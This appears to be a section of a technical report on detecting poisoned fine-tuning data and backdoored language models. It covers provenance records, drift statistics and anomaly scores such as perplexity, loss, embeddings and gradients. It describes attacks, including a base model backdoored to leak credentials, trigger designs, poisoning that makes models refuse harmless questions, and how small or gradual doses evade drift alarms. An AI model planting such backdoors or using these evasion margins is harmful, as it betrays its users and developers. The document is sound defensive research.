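A team can link these formats through shared hashes, using Croissant to describe the dataset, in-toto to record each cleaning step, SLSA to record the training run and a bill of materials to document the finished model.

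### Why the chain includes the base model

A team could have a complete record for each of its 50,000 pairs and still release a model with a backdoor, because a fine-tuned model inherits behaviour from its base model. The pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted did not survive later fine-tuning, but Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and found that the backdoor survived clean post-training (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). In their largest model, 92.7% of triggered prompts produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

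An attacker can also alter a model after its developer has released it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When triggered, the altered model disclosed project credentials. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft says that reliably detecting altered weights requires comparing them with the originals.

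A popular community model may be a fine-tuned version of a merged model whose parts come from three developers, and somebody could have planted a backdoor at any of those stages. The team's record should therefore contain the base model's hash, its developer's signature and the hash of every model between the original release and the copy the team uses. The team should also keep the original weights to compare with its copy. This comparison will not find a backdoor from the developer's own pretraining, because the original weights contain it too.

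In a joint paper summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish a model's provenance before testing its behaviour, and to record an unsigned model as an open risk. The same care makes sense for other models in the pipeline. A backdoor in a model that generates training answers can shape the training pairs, and a tampered reward model could let poisoned pairs through the filter.

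### What governments ask for

*AI Data Security* (May 2025) is the main official text on training data. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers fine-tuning and preference training as well as pretraining.

The agencies recommend hashes to detect changes to data in storage and in transit. They want the original dataset to carry a signature, and each revision to carry the signature of the person who made it. Like Dahme, they recommend signatures that quantum computers could not forge.

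For provenance, the agencies recommend a signed database to which users can only add entries, so that nobody can change the history unnoticed. Each lasting change to a piece of data gets a new entry noting what changed. The team should verify the database's certificate each time it opens the database for a training run. If the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the training and auditing the whole database.

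The agencies recommend using authoritative sources where possible. They also urge teams to consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify formally that their systems are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a vendor that has never looked for poison can sign it in good faith. A team would learn more by also asking which checks the vendor ran and what they found. The agencies suggest something similar, that curators and model developers should ideally provide evidence that their filtering works.

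Data crawled from the open web has no curated original to hash. The agencies suggest trusting an item only when many independent websites carry it, such as the same image with the same caption. This will seldom help with fine-tuning pairs, since an answer that a contributor wrote for the team exists nowhere else. The agencies think organisations that cannot examine web-crawled data properly should avoid it until there are better ways to establish trust.

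Fine-tuning tests published by Souly and colleagues in 2025 showed that a team cannot count on extra clean data to make a model more robust against a small number of poisoned examples. Earlier that year, NSA and its partners had suggested adding clean data until it outnumbered the poisoned examples.

A later text, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, covers the whole supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) dates the current version to March 2026 and lists the NSA and agencies from six other countries among its partners. The text is more explicit about the limits of hashes and signatures, which verify only that data matches its source and so miss any change made before publication. According to the agencies, records that show every change since a dataset's creation are still under development.

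They call using trusted sources a simple and effective way to reduce the risk, but say that for models it does not eliminate the risk. They also advise teams to quarantine and test outside data before using it, require bills of materials and keep a register of approved model versions. They write that attackers are already poisoning training data, but name no incident.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI. For each dataset, the group lists, among other things, an identifier, a hash, the licence, the software used to prepare it and its provenance, which covers the sources, the collection method, and the cleaning and labelling steps. For each model, it asks for a hash and information about lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. Whoever compiles the bill of materials should sign it.

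The G7 list is voluntary, and the group considers a bill of materials insufficient without other security tools. The list has a field for a model's hash algorithm but none for a dataset's, so a supplier could follow it and give an MD5 hash for a dataset without naming the algorithm. A team that receives such a bill of materials should ask for SHA-256 hashes.

### False statements and missing records

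A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement may still be false. An auditor can recompute a hash, rerun a script and look up a commit, but has to trust the signer on claims such as that a contributor wrote 400 pairs without help or that a vendor checked every label. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* mentions a tool that marks each entry in a bill of materials as declared, inferred or unresolved, which lets a reader see which entries rest only on someone's word.

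Automatic records can also be false if the person whose work they describe controls the program that writes them. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a system that trains a model, records the process with in-toto and signs the resulting bill of materials. Users can run only training workflows that the system's designers have approved in advance, because a user who could run any code during training could bypass the recording or falsify the bill of materials. This restriction limits what users can train. The system currently handles only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine learning library, so a team could not use it to fine-tune a chat model with its own code.

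An intruder could also break into an honest data vendor and add the 250 poisoned pairs before the vendor signs the file. Every signature would be genuine, and the chain would lead correctly to a vendor the team trusts. The provenance record would not reveal the poison beforehand, but once someone discovered the poison, the record would show which other datasets came from the same vendor.

Datasets and models often come without a provenance chain to follow. Most of the image datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined originally lacked even cryptographic hashes, the most basic part of a provenance record. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, found that developers of Chinese open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data. These findings cover image datasets and one group of models, so they do not give a rate for fine-tuning datasets. They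 do show that a team cannot assume the files it downloads will come with a usable record.

The team can start its own record on the day it downloads a file, noting the address, commit, date, licence and hash. It should enter "unknown" for anything earlier and inspect the file more closely than one with a complete history.

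## Drift checks and data validation

Provenance records often end with a contributor or publisher whom the team has to trust, so the team also needs to examine the data itself. The method that takes the least effort is to compare each new version of the dataset with a trusted reference set of examples known to be clean. The team looks for drift, which is a change in the statistical make-up of the data. Drift describes the version as a whole, so the team needs an anomaly score to judge individual pairs.

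Most tools for drift checks and data validation were built to catch accidents. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), from Google, argues that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain in a model's speed and accuracy. But an attacker may need to poison only 250 records, or even ten, far fewer than the thousands that a broken export script may damage at once.

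### Rules and counts

A schema is a set of rules that the data must meet. For fine-tuning pairs, it might require a prompt, a response and a source from an approved list, forbid any other field, and cap responses at 4,000 tokens. These rules reject a file from an unknown supplier or a pair with an unexpected system prompt, but they don't catch a fluent answer that contains insecure code.

TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source tool, can draft a schema from the statistics of existing data, which users are expected to review and correct. This review is essential for a team worried about poisoning, because a schema drafted from poisoned data may list the attacker's source as approved. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes a tool that suggests rules from a profile of the data and sets thresholds from past measurements, so the tool's suggestions need the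 same review.

Counting duplicates takes almost no extra work for a team that already has a hash for each record, since identical pairs have identical hashes. Finding near-duplicates requires searching for long shared phrases. That search can also expose a trigger, because a phrase that appears in 250 new pairs and nowhere in the reference set is easy to spot. If many prompts in the dataset mention 2025, the search would not expose the code backdoor that Bowen and colleagues tested, which used that year as its trigger.

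### Three measures of drift

The team can make a broader comparison by describing each pair by its length, language, topic and source. It can also compute an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Evidently AI's *Data drift algorithm*, which documents older versions of an open-source monitoring tool, treats text length and the share of unknown words as numerical columns, so the usual drift tests apply to them.

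The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether current customers still resemble those in the data behind a credit model. The team sorts examples into bins, such as topics or ranges of length. If q is a bin's share of the reference set and p its share of the new version, then

PSI = the sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

PSI is 0 when each bin's share of examples is unchanged. It grows when many examples move between bins, but movement within a bin has no effect. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that PSI becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one dataset and occupied in the other. Replacing the empty bin's zero share with a small number avoids this, but it may hide a completely new kind of example.

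The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic needs no bins, but it works only for values with a natural order, such as length. If F(x) is the share of examples with a value of x or less, then

D = the largest value of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)| over all x

D responds best to a shift in the bulk of the data. *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, from the documentation for NannyML, another monitoring tool, describes D as insensitive to changes in the tails, where unusually long answers would lie.

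In the running example, the 250 poisoned responses make up 0.5% of the new version, so they can shift D by at most 0.005, even if all of them are longer than every clean response. D exceeds about 0.0086 in 5% of comparisons between two clean random samples of 50,000 pairs, so a test at the usual 5% level would normally not flag the new version.

A team that tests each property separately can also miss unusual combinations. Answers about passwords and very short answers may each be as common as before, while very short answers about passwords have become far more common. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such changes because it compares whole embeddings. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to two similar embeddings and a low value to two dissimilar ones. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives its square as

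MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different examples from the reference set, and y and y′ are different examples from the new version. If the two datasets have the same make-up, examples are as similar across datasets as within them, and the result is close to zero. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

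A small dose can still be hard to find despite that guarantee. As *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains, MMD is the distance between the average positions of two datasets in a space that the kernel defines. If 0.5% of the new version is poison and the rest resembles the reference set, the average moves only 0.5% of the way from clean data to pure poison. MMD² is then 40,000 times smaller than for a dataset of pure poison, and random differences between clean samples can hide the shift.

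Evidently AI's older documentation describes another test for embeddings, which trains a classifier to tell reference data from new data. An AUROC well above 0.5 means the two datasets differ. In the running example, even a classifier that recognised all 250 poisoned pairs would reach only 0.5025, because the other 49,750 pairs look like the reference data.

### A common bin and a rare bin

Du Pisanie and colleagues cite a convention, which they trace to Lewis, that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data quality measures for medical AI, gives the same lower threshold but an upper one of 0.2. Evidently AI uses 0.1 as the default alarm level for its distance measures when the reference data has more than 1,000 rows.

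Suppose the team sorts its pairs into two bins, coding questions and everything else, and coding questions make up 10% of the reference set. If all 250 poisoned pairs are coding questions, the share of that bin rises to 10.45%. The calculation is

PSI = 0.0045 × ln(0.1045 / 0.1) − 0.0045 × ln(0.8955 / 0.9) ≈ 0.0002

The result is about 450 times too small to trigger an alarm at 0.1. Poison would have to make up about 12.5% of the dataset, or 6,250 pairs, to reach that level.

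The same 250 pairs stand out much more if they belong to a rare category, such as questions about one little-used payment library. The table compares the common bin with a rare bin that held 0.01% of the reference set.

| | Common bin | Rare bin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference set | 10% | 0.01% |
| Pairs expected among 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Pairs found after poisoning | about 5,225 | about 255 |
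| Share after poisoning | 10.45% | 0.51% |
| PSI | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Change in share, in percentage points | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Relative change in share | 4.5% | about 5,000% |

The rare bin's share has grown about 51-fold, yet PSI is only a fifth of the alarm level. A reviewer looking at the counts would see the problem immediately.

The choice of distance measure affects whether a drift check detects growth in a single category. NannyML tested several measures on samples of 7,000 points in 200 categories, one of which had grown sharply. In measures that add up the changes in all categories, many small random differences obscured the growth. The L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in any one category's share, revealed it. TensorFlow Data Validation uses this distance for categorical data.

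L-infinity gives almost the same value for the common bin and the rare bin in the table. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a measure that separates the two cases clearly by dividing each change by the bin's original share and taking the largest result. They caution that it raises more alarms when there are many small groups.

Suppose the team watches 10,000 rare bins with about five pairs each. If clean pairs fall into the bins at random, an alarm set at 15 pairs will go off by chance about twice per version, and one set at 20 almost never will. The 255 pairs in the table are far above either threshold. An attacker who needs only ten poisoned pairs would raise a bin from five to about 15, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

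Poisoned data is easier to notice in a category that was previously empty. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) added ten poisoned pairs to 1,000 clean ones to make models insert a chosen name or place into their answers for one type of task. The clean data had 50 pairs for each of 20 other tasks, so a count by task would have shown the poisoned task rising from zero to ten. This check works only if the team can label tasks reliably, and poison in one of the existing 20 tasks would have been harder to notice.

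### Comparing each source and each addition

Splitting the data by source also dilutes the poison less. In the running example, 40 contributors supplied 16,000 pairs, or about 400 each. If one contributor wrote all 250 poisoned coding questions, that batch would contain about 265 coding questions instead of the usual 40. The batch's PSI would be about 1.6, far above any common alarm level.

Some contributors specialise, so it is fairer to compare a batch with the same contributor's earlier work as well as with the whole reference set. The method helps much less when the poison comes from the larger public dataset, where 250 pairs are only about 0.7% of the data.

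The hash list can also narrow the comparison. If it shows that 48,000 of the 50,000 pairs were already in the last approved version, the team can test the 2,000 additions alone. The 250 poisoned pairs are 12.5% of those additions, enough to bring PSI to about 0.1 even in the common bin. Counts of rare items and separate comparisons for each source or for new pairs are therefore more useful than one index for the whole dataset.

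### Alarms from legitimate change

A team could try to catch the common-bin case by lowering the alarm level. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use the conventional levels without reference to error rates. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) finds that fixed levels trigger action too often in small samples and too rarely in large ones.

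du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to set a level by simulation. The team repeatedly draws random datasets of the right size from the reference shares, computes PSI for each draw, and takes the value that only 5% of the draws exceed. For two bins and 50,000 pairs, that value is about 0.00008. The PSI of 0.0002 in the common-bin example would then raise an alarm.

Many harmless changes would also trigger a drift check. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base of 100,000 in which the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, although the researchers think most practitioners would not care about so small a shift. Fine-tuning datasets often change for ordinary reasons, such as when a team adds a language or asks contributors for shorter answers.

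Running more tests produces more false alarms. A team that tests each of 768 embedding dimensions at the 5% level should expect about 38 alarms from clean data. *Drift Detection*, the documentation for the Python library DataEval, describes corrections for this. The stricter one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect.

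Too many alarms cause problems even when each one is easy to check. In *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) studied systems that regularly retrain models on new data. They report that engineering bugs corrupt some columns in almost every batch, so a team that blocks training too often ends up with outdated models. In a related paper, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, they say that existing validation methods produce too many false alarms.

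Provenance records can help separate expected drift alarms from unexplained ones. If the records show that the team ordered 3,000 Spanish pairs in June, a rise in Spanish needs no further explanation, but a simultaneous rise in questions about one payment library does. The Spanish pairs still need their own inspection, because an attacker who knows about a planned expansion can submit poisoned pairs as part of it.

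### Frozen and rolling references

A frozen reference stays the same until the team deliberately replaces it. A rolling reference changes over time, usually because the team compares each version with the one before. TensorFlow Data Validation compares consecutive batches, such as successive days of training data. NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods* describes comparing each new batch with a reference dataset, usually all of it.

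A rolling reference produces fewer alarms from gradual, legitimate change, but it also adapts to gradual poisoning. Suppose an attacker replaces another 250 clean pairs with poisoned coding questions every month while the dataset stays at 50,000 pairs. PSI measured against the previous month's data never rises above about 0.0002. After a year, the dataset contains 3,000 poisoned pairs, as does the reference for the next comparison.

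A frozen reference keeps the accumulated change visible, but PSI still responds slowly, reaching about 0.03 after a year and 0.1 only after 25 months. Counts in a rare bin again work better than PSI. If the attacker adds ten pairs a month to a bin that began with five, the twelfth month's rise from 115 to 125 looks trivial against the previous month, but the new count is 25 times the original.

With a frozen reference, legitimate changes also accumulate until nearly every comparison raises an alarm. A team can sensibly keep both references, using the previous version to find sudden changes and the frozen set to find slow ones. Replacing the frozen set should require the same inspection, approval and signature as a new dataset.

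The frozen reference set also has to be clean at the start, because any poison in it becomes part of what counts as normal. A team can read 2,000 pairs carefully, but a category that makes up 0.01% of the data will probably not appear among them. Tracking counts of rare categories therefore requires a much larger reference set, which the team cannot check as thoroughly.

### Tests against deliberate poisoning

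Few experiments have tested drift checks against an attacker. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) tried five standard detectors and one of their own on 12 streams of labelled data, such as sensor readings and network traffic. In one experiment they deliberately mislabelled between 5% and 25% of the examples.

The classifiers that relied on the standard detectors lost accuracy when 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong, but still worked acceptably. At higher rates the standard detectors began to fail, and accuracy often approached that of random guessing. The researchers' own detector, which learns what normal data looks like and limits the influence of suspicious examples, performed much better. They conclude that existing detectors cannot distinguish real drift from drift caused by an attacker.

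These results carry over only partly to fine-tuning. The lowest dose tested was ten times the 0.5% in the running example, and the experiment measured the classifier's remaining accuracy rather than how much of the poison a detector found. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) found that fixed, growing and sliding references each miss some changes, and that combining detectors can reduce the number missed. Neither study used prompt and response pairs, so the case for drift checks on fine-tuning data still rests mainly on calculations like those above.

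## Anomaly scores from text, loss, embeddings and gradients

Without a reward model, a team can compute an anomaly score for each pair from its wording, the model's loss on it, where its embedding lies relative to the others, or how it would change the model's parameters. Each score is useful only if poisoned pairs differ from clean ones in a particular way. In several tests, researchers found no such difference or the opposite one.

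### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of L tokens, with p the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × the sum of ln p over all tokens)

A text has a perplexity of 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/20. Perplexity can be calculated with one pass through a small, old model such as GPT-2, so the team doesn't need access to the model it is fine-tuning. A perplexity filter flags the texts with the highest values, on the assumption that the attacker has made the poisoned text less natural, for instance by inserting a rare string such as "cf" as a trigger.

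*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION, a defence that deletes words that raise a prompt's perplexity. The study planted backdoors in Meta's Llama-2-7B with four kinds of trigger: rare strings, a fixed sentence, separate words in different parts of the prompt, and a rewrite of the whole prompt in biblical style. On one question-answering dataset, WebQA, ONION cut the success rate of the rare-string attack from 85% to 6%. On the other three datasets, the same attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The biblical-style attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on all four datasets, probably because no single word stands out in it. ONION also made the model worse at its normal work. On a dataset of search questions, accuracy fell from about 75% to between 57% and 59%.

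ONION cleans prompts and does not rank training examples. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested perplexity as a filter for training data. They built three poisoned datasets that raise a model's benchmark score while planting a backdoor. In the MMLU dataset, made of multiple-choice questions, changing the format of the option labels makes the model answer with the content of option A. In the TweetEval dataset, made of tweets labelled by sentiment, the backdoor makes the model label any text about AI "negative". In the FalseReject dataset, it makes the model refuse harmless questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses. The researchers scored the inputs with GPT-2 and compared the poisoned ones with an equal number of clean ones.

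| | MMLU | TweetEval | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the training data | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Median perplexity, clean inputs | 24.65 | 233.11 | 92.39 |
| Median perplexity, poisoned inputs | 20.70 | 59.01 | 34.76 |
| AUROC when high perplexity counts as suspicious | 0.414 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| Poison caught at a false positive rate of at most 5% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| AUROC when high training loss counts as suspicious | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

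GPT-2 predicted the poisoned inputs better than the clean ones in all three datasets. The filter did worse than flagging 5% of the examples at random, which would have caught about 5% of the poison. In TweetEval and FalseReject, the trigger is a topic and the poisoned inputs are ordinary texts about it, so the filter was probably measuring how well GPT-2 predicts text on that topic, which has little to do with poisoning.

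### Training loss

The last row of the table comes from a different score. Training loss uses the same average as perplexity, but it covers only the response and uses the model that the team is fine-tuning:

loss = −(1/L) × the sum of ln p over the L tokens of the response, given the prompt

The score requires almost no extra computation during fine-tuning, because training computes the loss anyway. But the team needs a trial run on the untrusted data and a training service or program that reports the loss for each example.

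Wan and colleagues, whose experiment with 100 poisoned instructions is described above, proposed removing the examples with the highest loss. They expected a model to learn its ordinary task much faster than the poisoned behaviour, so poisoned examples would keep a high loss for longer.

Three later tests did not support this. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, studied an attack that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group of people. They fine-tuned Llama-7B for six passes on 10,000 examples, of which 1% were poisoned. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about what random deletion would achieve. In the running example, the same filter would discard 25,000 of the 50,000 pairs and leave about 130 of the 250 poisoned ones. Al Mamun and colleagues suspect that the poisoned refusals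 were easy to learn because the model had already learned to refuse during safety training.

In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Li (2026) found no poisoned examples among the 1,000 with the highest loss after a sentiment attack. The attack had poisoned about 2% of the data, so a random sample of 1,000 would have contained about 20.

Loss is the clearest failure in the table. Wu and colleagues measured it after two passes over the poisoned data and found AUROC values of 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000.

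### When poison scores low instead of high

An AUROC near 0 means nearly every poisoned example ranked as less suspicious than nearly every clean one. The loss separated the two groups, but the poisoned examples had unusually low loss and the filter flagged high loss. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so a filter for low loss would have reached 0.971 on MMLU and almost 1 on the other two datasets. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction might help.

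The loss was probably low because all the poisoned examples in a dataset teach one simple rule, such as answering "negative" to any text about AI. After two passes the model had learned that rule, while the clean examples still required it to work out a different answer for each input. If the researchers had measured the loss before any training, the wrong labels might have given the poisoned examples a higher loss than the clean ones. Whether poisoned examples have higher or lower loss can thus depend on when the team measures it, as well as on the attack.

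Wu and colleagues could tell whether the poisoned pairs had high or low loss because they had planted the poison. A team with an untrusted dataset doesn't know which pairs are poisoned, so it could flag both extremes, for example the 2.5% of pairs with the highest loss and the 2.5% with the lowest. That should catch poison like the TweetEval examples, but the lowest-loss pairs in a real dataset will probably include many clean ones, such as standard refusals, very short answers and near-duplicates.

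Reversing or doubling a filter also doesn't help when the score carries little information. The reversed perplexity score has an AUROC of only 0.586 on MMLU. In the test by Al Mamun and colleagues, the low-loss half of the data held 52% of the poison, so discarding it would have been about as wasteful as discarding the high-loss half.

As with drift tests, false alarms add up when a team tries many scores. If it uses four scores and filters both the high and low ends of each, it has eight filters. With each set to a false positive rate of 1%, together they can flag up to 8% of the clean pairs, or 3,980 in the running example. The team can narrow the choice by planting examples of an attack it is worried about in a copy of the dataset, training on the copy and checking where those examples score. Examples of a different attack may score at the opposite end.

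*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests defences under two assumptions about what the defender knows. A "basic" defender watches for poisoning but does not know the method or target. This defender sets one filter's threshold so that it flags 5% of the clean examples in other public datasets. An "oracle" defender knows the exact attack and can tune the same filter on a clean version of the poisoned dataset. Published results for a filter are easier to interpret when researchers state which defender they assumed, because a filter tuned with the oracle's knowledge may perform much worse when a team without that knowledge has to tune it.

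### Outliers in embedding space

For scores based on embeddings, the team runs each pair through a model and keeps the internal representation, perhaps several thousand numbers long. The team assumes that poisoned pairs lie apart from clean ones in that space, usually because they share a trigger or a target response.

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, look for the direction in which the representations vary most. If h is an example's representation, m is the mean of all representations and v is that direction, as a vector of length 1, then

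score = ((h − m) · v)²

The poison influences v only if it adds enough variance. If a share s of the examples is poisoned and their centre lies a distance d from the clean centre, they add s(1 − s)d² to the variance along the line between the two centres. For this to match the clean data's variance along its most variable direction, d has to be about 3.3 times the clean standard deviation in that direction with 10% poison, and about 14 times with 0.5% poison, as in the running example. If the poison is closer than this, v may follow the largest difference between clean examples, such as the difference between code and prose.

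Activation clustering, another early method, groups examples by their representations and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. Zhao and colleagues point out that many such defences were designed for images or for classification, where every example has one of a few labels. The defender can look for an odd group within each label. Free-text responses have no such labels, so a team has to choose its own groups, for instance by topic.

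Both methods need the model's internal representations and one forward pass per example. Zhao and colleagues compared their gradient method with CUBE, which trains a small encoder and clusters the representations it produces. With 10% of the data poisoned, CUBE caught 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples but also flagged many clean ones. In datasets without poison, it flagged 9% to 43% of examples.

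In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested filters against a less conspicuous attack, in which a contributor's prompt-response pairs make the finished model more likely to reveal questions that other contributors wrote. The poisoned pairs are on topic and contain nothing harmful. They mixed 100 poisoned pairs with 5,040 clean mathematics examples and tried three anomaly detectors: CVDD, which learns a description of normal text; DATE, which trains on artificial tasks about tokens and sequences; and SIK, which looks for outliers among text embeddings. Each detector scored the prompts alone, the responses alone and the complete pairs, and flagged the most unusual 2%. Furukawa and Oprea also asked a language model to judge the quality of each pair.

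They report results as F1, which combines precision (the poisoned share of all flagged examples) and recall (the true positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Filter and the text it scored | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD, responses | 36.9% | 38.8% | 0.378 |
| CVDD, complete pairs | 13.6% | 14.3% | 0.139 |
| DATE, prompts | 2.0% | 40.0% | 0.038 |
| Language model as judge, complete pairs | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.024 |
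| SIK, responses | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| The other five combinations | 0% | 0% | 0.000 |

Scoring responses with CVDD did far better than flagging 2% of examples at random, which gives a precision and recall of about 2%. But it missed about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples. In another experiment, Furukawa and Oprea found that 50 poisoned examples were enough to make one model reproduce 3.71 times as many training questions almost word for word as it did after clean fine-tuning. A team would also have had to choose the right detector and the right text to score in advance, because the same CVDD detector found no poisoned examples when it scored the prompts.

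Many of the poisoned prompts in this attack followed one template, so searching for long shared phrases, as described under drift checks, might have found more of them. That search would not help against an attacker who words each prompt differently.

### Gradient patterns

The gradient of an example's loss shows how training on that example would change the model's parameters. Poisoned examples work only by changing the parameters, so a gradient score is more directly related to the harm than a score based on wording.

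GradSentry, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, scores each example in four steps.

1. It computes the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns the internal representation into a probability for every possible next token. This gradient is a large matrix, and the method keeps an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns.

2. It finds the 16 largest singular values of that smaller matrix. Each measures how strongly the gradient acts along one of several independent directions.

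3. It divides each singular value by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and computes the normalised spectral entropy:

H = −(the sum of p × ln p over the 16 shares) ÷ ln 16

4. It flags the example if H is above a threshold. The program sets the threshold at the low point between two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there are no two clear peaks.

H is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction, 0.5 if it is split equally among four directions and 1 if it is split equally among all 16. Zhao and colleagues reason that a clean example mainly reinforces what the model already does, which concentrates the gradient in a few directions. A poisoned example, they argue, spreads the gradient out because it has to preserve the ordinary task and also link the trigger to a new output.

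They tested the method on four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples, using the four triggers from the ONION test and poisoning 10% of the data. The rival gradient method, GraCeFul, compresses the gradients and clusters them. In the following table, the precision figures are calculated from the published recall and F1, and the ranges cover all datasets and triggers.

| Method | Recall at 10% poison | Precision at 10% poison | Examples flagged when the data had no poison |
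|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98–100% | 19–55% | 9–43% |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | about 100% | 4–48% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 54–99.8% | 0.06–11% |

GradSentry caught every poisoned example, and the backdoor never worked after filtering. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poison on WebQA, yet the backdoors failed there too. But when the WebQA data was entirely clean, GraCeFul flagged almost half of the examples, because clustering tends to produce a separate group even when there is no poison.

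Zhao and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of the data from 1% to 90%, and GradSentry's recall stayed at 100%. Its F1 averaged 82% at shares of up to 5%. The clustering methods' F1 fell to 50% or less once most of the data was poisoned. GradSentry's recall was also 100% with both full-parameter training and LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only small added matrices. On one dataset, poisoned examples also had higher entropy in six other models, but the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80, so teams cannot reuse one model's threshold for another.

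Precision would vary much more in the running example, where only 0.5% of the pairs are poisoned. At the false positive rate from clean WebQA, GradSentry would flag about 5,300 clean pairs along with the 250 poisoned ones. At the rate from clean FreebaseQA, another of the four datasets, it would flag about 30 clean pairs. A team can estimate its own rate by running the method on its trusted reference set.

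These are the best results for any score in this group, but a simple text search would also have caught the attacks, because every poisoned response ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. The high entropy may come from that odd ending. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and disguises the gradient. Recall was still 100%, but the responses kept the malicious ending. They did not test insecure code, political slant or other poison in which the whole response reads naturally.

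GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion parameters, so 50,000 pairs would take 17 to 42 minutes on hardware like the researchers'. It can run before any fine-tuning, but it needs the model's weights. A team that fine-tunes a closed model through a company's service would have to compute the scores with an open-weight model and hope they also apply to the closed one.

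The choice of layer also matters. In the middle layers, the score separated clean from poisoned examples with an F1 of 95% at the best possible threshold. But the automatic threshold flagged every example in the dataset, so the score would not have helped a defender without labels.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example were missing. Koh and Liang applied this old statistical tool to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They also showed that an attacker can use it to find changes to training images that will flip a prediction.

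Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on training example z, g(q) the gradient of the loss on a chosen output q, and N the number of training examples. Then

influence of z on q ≈ (1/N) × g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here H is the Hessian, a matrix describing how the training loss curves as the parameters change. A large positive value means that removing z would raise the loss on q, so z helped teach the model that output. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explains that the estimate is local because it extrapolates from a tiny change in one example's weight. Poisoned examples act together, so the effect of removing 250 of them can differ from the sum of their separate estimates.

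Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impossible for a language model, because with a billion parameters H would have 10¹⁸ entries. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) replaces H with a much smaller approximation. According to *IF-GUIDE* (2025), its main assumptions are that the layers are independent of one another and that, within a layer, the activations are independent of the gradients. Each layer's part of H then splits into two small matrices, which are easy to invert. The eigenvalue correction re-estimates the curvature along each direction defined by the eigenvectors of these matrices.

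According to Li, Anthropic's researchers have used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The eigenvalue correction still requires an extra pass over a sample of data and a lot of storage. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) leaves out the correction and makes two further simplifications, because it compares whole batches of prompts with clean batches, and rougher scores are enough for that.

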